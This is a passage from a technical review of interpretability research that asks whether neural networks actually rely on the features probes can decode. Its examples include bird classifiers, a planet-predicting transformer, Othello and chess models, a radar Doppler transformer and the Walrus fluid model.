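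They then showed the same networks birds on a plain grey background. Accuracy rose to 93.7% and 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The networks could tell the birds apart, but the background overrode this when it was present. They may have learned about birds from the large general image collection they had already trained on. But the researchers found much the same with networks trained from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the halves were perfectly correlated, the network relied on the digit alone and scored 0% on the worst mismatched group. In two of the three versions of this task, a linear classifier trained on the network's last-layer features still recovered the harder image's class with high accuracy.

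Kirichenko and colleagues also changed what the networks relied on. They kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer on a small set of pictures in which the background didn't predict the bird. The resulting classifiers relied mainly on the bird and matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard tests. This resembles Liao and Cao's added head, but the new layer does the network's original job of naming the bird, so it better demonstrates that a network can use or not use the same features depending on how its last layer was trained. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) extends the result to a popular method that trains the entire network to do well on its worst group. Most of that method's advantage came from better weights in the last layer, and its features were not much better than those from ordinary training.

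Networks with shortcuts don't always keep the core feature intact. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) distinguishes between forgetting a core feature and underusing it. Every probe score for Liao and Cao's twelve models was 1.00, so they are a pure case of underuse, which a probe could not have revealed. If a network had partly forgotten the feature, a lower probe score would be a warning.

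*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a language model's internal activations predict whether its answer will be correct. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. Features with a demonstrated causal role in the model's behaviour predicted correctness out of distribution better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. This result supports Liao and Cao's general idea on a much wider range of tasks, with a different measure.

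The result of a reliance test run on familiar data may not hold on unfamiliar data, as with the toy network whose output stopped following $x_1$ above 10. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) addresses this problem for physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a known equation as well as to fit data. It proposes finding links between physical variables and internal activations, checking them by intervention, and then checking them again under conditions unlike those in which they were found. If researchers already suspect a particular shortcut, a simpler option is to test the model on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Interchange is more useful when such examples are hard to produce.

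## Newton's law in a planet-predicting transformer and the board in an Othello model

Another way to test what a network has learned is to train it a little further on a new task and see how it generalises. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with a transformer that predicts the positions of planets, and concluded that it had not learned Newton's law of gravitation. They reached a similar conclusion about networks that predict moves in Othello. That was more surprising, because earlier researchers had changed the moves such a network predicted by editing its internal representation of the board.

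### Predicting orbits

Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate solar systems with one to ten planets. They left out the planets' pull on each other, which was tiny because no planet had more than a thousandth of our Sun's mass. They recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations, either a week or six months apart, that listed the coordinates of the planets and their sun. The training set contained 10 million sequences.

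A transformer reads and predicts tokens, which are items from a fixed list. To turn positions into tokens, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate's range, −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

The transformer predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

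Accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law, however. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and anyone who knows the ellipse and how the planet moves along it over time can predict where the planet will be.

### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues use what they call an inductive bias probe to test whether a network prefers generalisations that fit a given law. Unlike a linear probe, this test involves retraining the network and looking only at its answers.

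The simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The network reads a sequence of moves (left, right or stay) and learns to predict the next one. The sequences "right, stay" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so a network that generalises by position should treat them alike.

1. Decide what the law counts as the state. Here it is the walker's position.
2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of 100 sequences with those labels. Sequences that end in the same state always have the same label.
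3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on this dataset, which means training it further from its existing weights.
4. Record the copy's answers on sequences outside the dataset.
5. Repeat with 100 different datasets, and compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the answer after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The test gives two scores:

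$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer whenever the state is the same. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states. Both are necessary because a network that always answers 1 would be perfectly consistent within each state but wouldn't distinguish between states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

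On the line of five positions, the pretrained transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time, but its R-IB was only 0.483 and its D-IB 0.677. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.782 on R-IB and 0.921 on D-IB.

For planets, the test uses a continuous state, a list of six numbers covering masses, relative position and relative velocity. Each small dataset uses a random weighted sum of these numbers as its label. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues fit a simple model, the oracle, that receives the true state. If the network generalises as the oracle does, inputs with similar oracle answers should also have similar network answers. Instead, the fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

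### Fine-tuning the network to output force

A random weighted sum of masses and velocities is an odd thing to predict, so Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on force, which physicists care about. Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, training it on the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well.

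They then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 systems with one planet each. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions, each of which they call a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
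| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search on the oracle's predictions found the true law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

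The formulas don't support that conclusion. According to the appendix, each "galaxy" is a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. Five random samples of one function should give about the same formula if the formula fits. Five unrelated formulas suggest that the search found none that fitted well and returned a different one each time. The formula for galaxy 2 contains only $m_1$ and the one for galaxy 5 only $m_2$. One of these must be the planet's mass, which is so close to zero in solar units that the formula containing it is practically a constant.

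The size of the force was also an unfair target. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a planet can follow the same path as one a hundred times lighter, even though the force on it is 100 times larger. The network received only the paths, while the oracle received the masses. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data, which reveal the missing factor. But the network would have had to learn a separate factor for each of 1,000 orbits.

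Two of their other results do not have this problem. In the experiment on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion of both bodies depends on the masses, and the search returned $F \propto m_1/e^r$. So there is good evidence that these networks do not generalise by Newton's law after fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that they use a patchwork of other laws.

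Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. They did not tell the models that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining moments were poor.

### Reading force out of smaller networks

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain and fix this failure. They first examined how the original network represents position. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own vector of 768 numbers, initially random, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. A linear probe on the trained vectors recovered each bin's coordinate with R² of about 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this map a "deal breaker" because the network has to measure distance to compute gravity.

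That claim seems too strong. The original network's predictions are extremely accurate, so it must have learned a lot about where the bins are. The information may be in a form that a linear probe can't read, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

They found that a good linear map is easier to learn with fewer bins. In a simpler test with sine waves, $1-R^2$ fell roughly as the 1.15th power of the amount of data and rose as the 1.33rd power of the number of bins. Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem, but small errors then build up over a long forecast. Adding random noise to the inputs during training mostly fixed this.

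With these changes, they trained new, smaller networks on orbits around a fixed sun and varied how many past positions each network received. They then used linear probes to look for the force (its size and its x and y components) and the shape of the ellipse. The shape measures included its two half-widths and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the orbit's closest point to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits.

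A network that saw only two positions, which Liu and colleagues call Newtonian, gave an R² of about 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. A network that saw 100 positions, which they call Keplerian, gave about 0.9 for force and about 0.998 for the ellipse. The Keplerian networks made better long forecasts.

All of this evidence comes from linear probes, with the best layer chosen for each quantity. Liu and colleagues did not change a network's internal representation of force to see whether its prediction changed. They write that "the network 'knows' Force, but does not explicitly output Newton's equations", and that researchers must know what to look for before they can probe for it. Yet they describe the two-position networks as "internally computing gravitational forces", which a probe cannot establish.

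The two papers tested different networks in different ways. Liu and colleagues probed the original network for coordinates, not for force, and Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks without probing their activations. Together, the papers therefore don't show that a network encodes force but doesn't use it.

### Why a high probe score for force is weak evidence

A network that predicts the next position correctly can make force decodable without computing it as a step. The following argument is not in either paper. Let $\mathbf r(t)$ be the planet's position and $\mathbf a$ its acceleration, which equals the force on a planet of unit mass. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

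$$\mathbf r(t\pm\Delta t)\approx \mathbf r(t)\pm \mathbf v\,\Delta t+\tfrac12\mathbf a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf v$ is the velocity. Adding the two versions cancels the velocity and gives

$$\mathbf a\approx\frac{\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)-2\mathbf r(t)+\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)}{\Delta t^2}.$$

The two-position network receives $\mathbf r(t)$ and $\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)$ and is trained to predict $\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)$. If a late layer contains all three in linear form, a linear probe can recover the acceleration by weighting the previous, current and next positions in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1, regardless of how the network computed the next position.

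With Liu and colleagues' time step of 0.2, a planet at $x=1$ on a circular orbit with $r=1$ and $GM=1$, where $M$ is the sun's mass, has $x=0.98007$ both one step earlier and one step later. The formula gives $(0.98007-2+0.98007)/0.04=-0.997$, and the true acceleration is −1.

This explanation has limits because Liu and colleagues included very elongated orbits, with eccentricities up to 0.8 (0 is a circle). A planet on such an orbit moves so fast near the sun that a step of 0.2 is not short. The table compares the formula with the true acceleration at the closest approach.

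| Half the ellipse's long axis | Eccentricity | True acceleration | Acceleration from three positions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.04 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 19.4 | 0.19 |

So three positions are enough to explain a high score on near-circular orbits, but not an R² of 0.999 over the whole dataset. They also don't explain the score for the size of the force, which is not a linear function of the force's components.

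But there is a second reason for caution, and it covers every orbit. Liu and colleagues set $GM=1$ throughout, so the force is exactly $-\mathbf r/|\mathbf r|^3$ and depends on nothing except the current position, which the network receives as input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a useful way to think about this. He compares a probe's score with a floor, which is how well some simple part of the input already predicts the quantity, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. He then reports

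$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

Force can be predicted perfectly from the current position alone, so even a probe score of 1, the maximum, can't show that the network inferred anything hidden. It can show that a layer holds force in a more convenient form than the raw coordinates do. An untrained network with the same inputs would be the natural comparison.

To test whether the two-position network relies on force, researchers could replace its force signal with one from another orbit and change nothing else. By the formula above, the predicted position should then move by the change in acceleration times $\Delta t^2$. If the inward pull rises from 1 to 1.5, for example, the predicted position should be 0.02 closer to the sun.

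The intervention would have to come before the layer where a probe can read the next position. In later layers, the force direction partly overlaps with the output, so any shift in the prediction could be a mechanical result of that overlap, as in the output-entangled cases of Liao and Cao. Training on several values of $GM$ would also help, because position alone would no longer determine force. In the 100-position network, the same experiment on the ellipse's shape would show whether predictions follow the transplanted ellipse, the transplanted force, or neither.

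### Editing the board in an Othello network

Researchers have done the experiment on Othello models that is missing for the planet model. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. The list of moves therefore determines the board, but recovering the board from it requires working out every flip.

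Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer called OthelloGPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board. It had 25.3 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal play, according to Cao, Hindupur and Ba's *From States to Dynamics* (2026). *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares in the trained network and 26.2% in an untrained one. Linear probes did little better than chance.

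Nanda and colleagues (2023) found out why. Linear probes work almost perfectly if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than "black", "white" and "empty". A disc's colour is the product of two ±1 values, like the product of the two ±1 units that a linear probe can't read. The first value is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Their product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

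Garg's floor confirms that the choice of labels matters. The floor is the accuracy of a simple model that records who placed each disc but ignores all flips. Under the black-and-white labels, the floor is 80% of squares and the linear probe gets 74%, so the probe gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. Under the "mine" and "yours" labels, the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%.

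Both groups also tested whether the network relies on the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probes decoded a different board, such as one with a single disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding a probe's direction to the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that Li and colleagues edited several layers at once, although editing a single layer also had some effect. This fits with the network building and using the board across many layers, since later layers can then restore what an edit to one layer removed.

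The finding has held up in newly trained networks. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on ordinary Othello and on variants with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. They edited the networks' representations of squares by adding probe directions at all eight layers, and measured errors by comparing each network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board. In a network that had learned two games, the directions from one game worked nearly as well on the other. They warn that editing every layer may be more than is needed.

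*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the prevailing view that the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The editing experiments are good evidence for this view on the task the network was trained on.

### Use on one task and transfer to another

Vafa and colleagues' results seem contradictory. Their Othello transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its R-IB was 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of a network that had learned nothing about Othello before fine-tuning. Its D-IB was 0.624, lower than that network's 0.843.

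Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was grouping boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, for instance if they differ only in a disc that is not part of any line a player could trap. The transformer's D-IB score was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves, so it confused boards more often when they allowed the same moves. The other four architectures showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

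This is compatible with the editing experiments because an edit can only reveal reliance if it changes which moves are legal. If researchers flip a disc that affects no legal move, the network should give the same prediction whether or not it uses that disc. So the successful edits show that the network relies on the parts of the board that affect which next moves are legal, the same parts that Vafa and colleagues found it uses to generalise.

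The two tests also differ in that editing tests whether the output depends on the board, while R-IB tests whether the fine-tuned answer depends on anything else. Suppose a network represents the board perfectly but also represents the last move, and fine-tuning on 100 examples happens to make the answer depend on the last move. Two games that reach the same board by different last moves will then get different answers, which lowers R-IB even though the network's original predictions relied on the board.

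D-IB has a similar weakness, because its random labels treat two boards that differ by one disc as unrelated, while a network that represents each square separately will treat them as similar. The scores also depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. When it increased from 10 to 500 examples, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578 and its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* why the network represents irrelevant squares, meaning those that don't affect the next legal moves. The network has to compute which discs have flipped, so these representations can't be only leftover input. They trained an Othello transformer and found that relevant squares could be decoded with probes better than irrelevant ones. The gap widened in deeper layers, but the irrelevant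 squares could still be decoded above chance.

They then retraced the training run and split each weight update into three parts. The first comes from predicting the next move. The second comes from predicting later moves, since a transformer can use activations from earlier moves, and a square that is irrelevant now may matter later. The third arises because the network applies the same weights at every move, so a calculation that is useful at move 30 also runs at move 12.

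For squares that affect the next move, the first part clearly helped the representation form (95% confidence interval 2.85 to 12.38, in units of the influence measure). For irrelevant squares, its effect was indistinguishable from zero (−4.69 to 2.74), but the later predictions (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared weights (2.93 to 9.91) both contributed. So a network can compute something it doesn't need for its current output because it is useful elsewhere.

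Vafa and colleagues' own data also show that pretraining helps with some new tasks that depend on the board position. They trained the transformer to answer three questions about the position after each move, starting either from random weights or from the weights it had learned by predicting moves.

| New task | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
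| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs on the edge squares? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The first question depends on every disc, including those that affect no legal move. A network that had learned only the legal moves would have trouble answering it, so much of the information about the rest of the board must be available for new tasks.

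Vafa and colleagues use these tasks to argue that networks with better inductive-bias scores transfer better. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on the three tasks and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but give them without a sign. Recalculating them from the published tables, for all five architectures with and without pretraining, gives correlations of the same size that are negative, meaning networks with higher ratios tended to have lower accuracy. Much of the correlation comes from one untrained network with a ratio of about 23 (the others range from 1.4 to 4.5), but the sign is also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. The tables therefore don't show that the inductive-bias probe predicts success on new tasks.

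A model's reliance on the board can also vary with its training data. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Vafa and others on an OthelloGPT trained on championship games. The model sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games had neither problem.

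Cao and colleagues themselves studied the version trained on random games. The total probability it gives to illegal moves stays below about 7% for nearly the whole game. Linear probes can decode from its activations whether a move was legal and which rule an illegal move broke. They leave it to future work to test whether changing those activations would make the network play illegally, so for now the result shows only that this information can be decoded.

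The evidence that networks rely on the board they represent is weaker for chess than for Othello. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and report that in most of them, the board positions that probes decode play no causal role in predicting the next move. In one test, an opponent chose legal moves that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. If a network relied on the decoded board, it should have made more illegal moves against this opponent than against random play. All 12 networks trained on random games made illegal moves in fewer games. For example, the network trained on the largest random dataset with ordinary next-token training made an illegal move in 54.1% of games against this opponent and 67.3% of games against random moves. However, the probes read only the last layer, where a network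 may already have turned the board into a choice of move. The strongest Othello edits covered several layers or all of them.

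## The Doppler law and fluid flow in two physics transformers

Researchers can change a quantity in a law of physics by a known amount and check whether a network's output changes by the amount the law predicts. This is the equivalent of editing the board in an Othello network. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) did roughly this with a small transformer that predicts radar signals. Two other groups studied Walrus, a much larger transformer that predicts fluid flow. One group steered it and the other searched it for interpretable features, but neither tested whether Walrus normally relies on what they found.

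### From body movements to radar signals

The radar network comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *MoCap2Radar* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2025). They put 53 reflective markers on one man and used motion-capture cameras and a 5.8 GHz radar simultaneously to record him walking. The transformer receives the markers' positions over one second and predicts the radar's spectrum for that second, which is the strength of the returning signal at each of 256 frequencies. The researchers trained it on straight walks and tested it on a walk in which he wandered around the room.

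A moving body shifts the frequency of the radar waves it reflects. The Doppler law gives the shift as

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength, here about 5.2 cm, and $v$ is the radial velocity, the speed along the line between the radar and the body. At 1 metre per second, the shift is about 39 Hz. Chen and colleagues stress that neither $f$ nor $v$ appears in the training data. That is true, but both are close at hand, because $v$ is the rate at which a marker's distance from the radar changes, and the output is already sorted by frequency.

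Unlike a pendulum's energy, radial velocity is not redundant, because the network can't work out the right frequency from positions at a single moment. But it could still use the direction people are facing as a shortcut, because they usually walk that way.

*What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) reports signs of such a shortcut. It compares a transformer with a variant that lacked temporal attention, the part that combines information from different moments. The two had similar errors in the predicted spectrum, 4.82 and 4.95 decibels. But the full version's average predicted frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the law's prediction, while the variant's had a correlation of only 0.30. Reversing the radial motion should have changed the sign of the frequency shift. It did so in 68% of frames for the full version and 5% for the variant.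 The variant probably inferred the direction of movement from posture, which stays mostly the same when the motion is reversed.

### Scaling the velocity

*LAWFUL* examines a similar transformer, with 3.2 million parameters. The network turns positions into spectra and the law turns velocities into frequencies, so Chen and colleagues needed two conversions, which they call bridges, to compare the network with the law.

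The input bridge calculates each marker's radial velocity from its distance to the radar just before and just after each moment. The output bridge reduces the network's spectrum to its average frequency, weighted by power. The Doppler law gives one frequency per marker, and the researchers average these too, giving more weight to body parts with a larger surface because they reflect more of the signal.

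They then altered the recorded walks. They split each marker's movement between two frames into a part towards or away from the radar and a part across that line. They multiplied the first part by a factor $\alpha$, left the second alone, and added up the movements to get a new path. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the man approaches the radar at half speed, and with $\alpha = -1$, he moves away where he originally approached. Under the law, the average frequency should also be multiplied by $\alpha$.

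For each $\alpha$, let $\hat m_f(\alpha)$ be the slope of the network's new frequencies against its original ones, and $\hat m_g(\alpha)$ the same slope for the law, which is approximately $\alpha$. The consistency score is

$$M = 1-\frac{\sum_\alpha\big(\hat m_f(\alpha)-\hat m_g(\alpha)\big)^2}{\sum_\alpha\big(\hat m_g(\alpha)-\bar m_g\big)^2},$$

where $\bar m_g$ is the average of the law's slopes. A perfect match scores 1.

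Chen and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ between −1.16 and 1.16, where 1.16 is approximately the ratio of the highest radial speed the radar can resolve (2.6 m/s) to the highest in the training data (2.24 m/s). The network scored 0.988, which means a typical error of about 0.07 in the slope if the values of $\alpha$ were evenly spread over the range. A network whose output didn't respond at all would have a slope of 1 for every $\alpha$ and score about −2.2.

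The score tests whether frequency is proportional to velocity, but not whether the constant is $2/\lambda$. It compares the network's new frequencies with its own original ones, so a network whose frequencies were all double the correct values would get the same score. The ordinary prediction error would reveal a wrong constant.

### Which components carry the response

To find out what happens inside the network, Chen and colleagues divided it into 18 components. One half of the network combines information across markers, and the other half combines it across moments. Each half has eight attention heads, which do the combining, and one small feed-forward network.

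They ran two tests on sets of these components.

1. In the sufficiency test, the network processes the original walk, but the chosen components receive the activations they had on the altered walk. If the output responds as if the whole walk had changed, the chosen components are enough.
2. In the necessity test, all the other components receive the altered activations and the chosen ones keep their original activations. If the response disappears, the network needs the chosen components.

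As a control, they repeated the tests with activations from randomly selected parts of the recording. They built the set by repeatedly adding the component that most improved the sufficiency score, then removed any newly added component the set didn't need. The table shows their results converted to consistency scores. The whole network scores 0.988.

| Number of components | Sufficiency test | Sufficiency test, random source | Necessity test |
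|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 0.64 | −1.12 | −1.44 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −1.40 | −2.09 |
| 6 | 0.81 | −1.53 | −2.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.06 | −2.51 |

Nine of the 18 components recover 91% of the original score. Seven of the nine are in the half that combines moments, as expected for a velocity. A network with no response scores −2.2 rather than 0, so the percentage understates how much the smaller sets contribute. The first three components cover about 85% of the distance from −2.2 to 0.988.

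The random-source control shows that the components must carry activations from the matching altered walk. It doesn't compare these nine components with other sets of nine, so it can't show that they are special. Chen and colleagues also appear to have chosen and scored the set on the same recordings, so the score on new recordings may be a little lower.

They also trained linear probes for radial velocity, and the results illustrate a deployment gap inside a single network. The nine components outside the chosen set gave a probe R² of 0.35, while the best single attention head inside it gave 0.21, partly because the first probe had more inputs. But when only the outside components received the altered activations, the response to velocity disappeared. The attention heads that entered the set first, numbers 6 and 7 in the temporal half, had R² values of only 0.15 and 0.07. Head 2 had the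 highest value of any single head but entered only in the set of nine, so choosing heads by probe score would have meant starting with the wrong ones.

The six temporal heads and one spatial head in the set together reach an R² of 0.76, so the velocity seems to be spread over several heads. Head 6 gives most weight to the earliest moments in the second and head 7 to the latest, and Chen and colleagues suggest that together they could compute the velocity by comparing the marker's distance at two times. Replacing only the heads' attention patterns, which determine how much weight each moment gets, recovered a score of 0.64. Replacing only the information the heads pass on gave −0.32. The researchers think the network uses a shorter or longer time gap depending on the speed. This fits the results, but they did not test whether forcing the network to use a particular gap changed its frequencies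 accordingly.

### Sideways motion and the edge of the range

A network that obeys the Doppler law should also respond very little to motion across the line to the radar, which produces almost no frequency shift. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the radial motion and scaling the sideways motion. The full network and the nine components both responded little throughout, whereas a network that had learned "faster movement means higher frequency" would have responded to the scaling. With all motion removed, the frequency shift should be zero. The full network met this condition, the nine components deviated slightly, and the other nine deviated a lot.

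Chen and colleagues also extended the radial test to $\alpha = \pm 2$. Outside ±1.16, neither the network nor the nine components followed the law closely. They point out that these speeds exceed both what the radar can measure and what the network saw in training, and that the test can't separate the two explanations. The network's limited output range is probably a third explanation. The output covers frequencies up to about 128 Hz in each direction, which corresponds to 3.3 m/s, so once $\alpha$ passes about 1.5, the fastest movements have Doppler shifts that the network can't output.

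The radar sets the test's 2.6 m/s limit; the Doppler law holds well beyond that speed. The limit is only 16% above the fastest speed in the training data, so the test is better evidence about unfamiliar movements, such as a man gliding backwards while facing forwards, than about unfamiliar speeds. Still, checking a whole range of values improves on most interventions, which use pairs of ordinary inputs, because it can expose a network like the earlier toy example, whose output followed the law only below 10.

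The result is weakest for negative values of $\alpha$, where the nine components stop following the law sooner than they do for positive values. Other components may therefore be involved in reversing the sign. In their earlier paper, Chen and colleagues found that the type of network used in *LAWFUL* got the sign right in only 69.5% of frames when they reversed the motion, where guessing gives 50%. This accuracy can be compatible with a score of 0.988 because the slope gives the most weight to frames with large frequency shifts, while the sign test counts every frame equally. But the low accuracy suggests that the network may still rely partly on posture when movement is slow.

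For one network and one linear law, *LAWFUL* mainly shows that the output changes in proportion to velocity and identifies which components carry the change. A probe could have shown that velocity is present, but neither of these results. The tests don't isolate velocity inside the network, because they copy a component's entire activations and the altered walks also change the markers' positions. Replacing only the part of the activations that encodes velocity would be a more direct test. Chen and colleagues also note that they always scaled the whole body's motion by the same factor and measured only the average frequency. A moving arm adds finer structure to the spectrum, which other components may produce.

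### Steering Walrus

Walrus is a general-purpose flow predictor, like Poseidon-B. It has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from simulations of 19 physical scenarios, including ordinary fluids, plasmas and exploding stars. Given several snapshots of a system, it predicts the next one, and it can use its own predictions as input to predict later ones.

*Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions in Walrus's activations that control physical features. The team began with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices. They averaged the activations over simulations with vortices and subtracted the average over smooth ones. Then they added or subtracted this difference at every prediction step and rescaled the activations to their original size.

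Subtracting the direction from a flow with two large vortices gradually removed them. But Walrus predicts how each snapshot differs from the last, so an intervention that only suppressed those changes would also have left the initial smooth flow in place. The researchers therefore also added the direction to a smooth flow. This produced vortices, faint at low strengths and well formed at about 0.4 to 0.5, so the intervention was not simply freezing the flow.

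They used the same method to find directions for diffusion and speed. The diffusion direction, derived from simulations where a dye spreads quickly or slowly, blurred or sharpened the boundaries between fluids. The speed direction, derived from the same simulations sampled at different frame rates, made vortices form earlier or later.

The vortex and speed directions also affected other systems. In a simulation of colliding gases, the vortex direction increased the number and size of rotating regions, especially along shock fronts, where real vortices tend to form. The speed direction made the shock fronts move faster. In a chemical system with no fluid vortices, the vortex direction turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues take this as a sign that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation.

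Fear and colleagues varied the strength and sign of the intervention, but they don't report steering with random directions of the same size, so it isn't clear how specific the effects are. They also intervened in the last of Walrus's 40 blocks, just before the decoder that turns activations back into a flow. A direction there may produce vortices in the output without having any role in how Walrus normally predicts them. They raise this possibility themselves when they ask whether the intervention simulates a vortex or cosmetically shifts the output to resemble one.

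They judged mostly by eye how physical the steered flows were. The pressure and velocity changed along with the dye, often plausibly. But subtracting the vortex direction from a smooth flow inverted the pressure pattern, even though the flow had no vortices to remove. Smooth flows far from forming vortices needed such strong steering that the pressure and one velocity component became completely distorted.

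The pressure was probably inverted because the original direction contains a separate value for every location in the flow. It therefore holds something like a picture of where vortices usually are in the simulations, and subtracting it adds the negative of that picture. When Fear and colleagues averaged the direction over all locations, the inversion disappeared and the steered flows looked more natural, but the vortices were smaller and less well formed, even with stronger steering. Despite these weaker effects, the averaged version is better evidence for a general vorticity direction.

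### A feature that tracks enstrophy

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, looked further inside Walrus, at block 20, and did not intervene. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on its activations for shear flow. To decide which features to examine, they used enstrophy, a measure of the total amount of rotation in a flow:

$$\mathcal E=\int |\omega|^2\,dx,$$

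where $\omega$ is the vorticity, the local rate of spin. For one reference simulation, they compared the enstrophy at each time step with each feature's total activation. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85.

That is weak evidence of a discovery, because many other features also correlate with enstrophy. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald set a significance threshold of 0.30 by randomly shuffling the enstrophy values, which produced correlations below 0.30 in 99% of cases. According to the main text, about 10% of the features exceeded the threshold, or about 2,250. (A caption in the appendix gives 6%, or about 1,350.) They conclude that enstrophy doesn't distinguish well between features.

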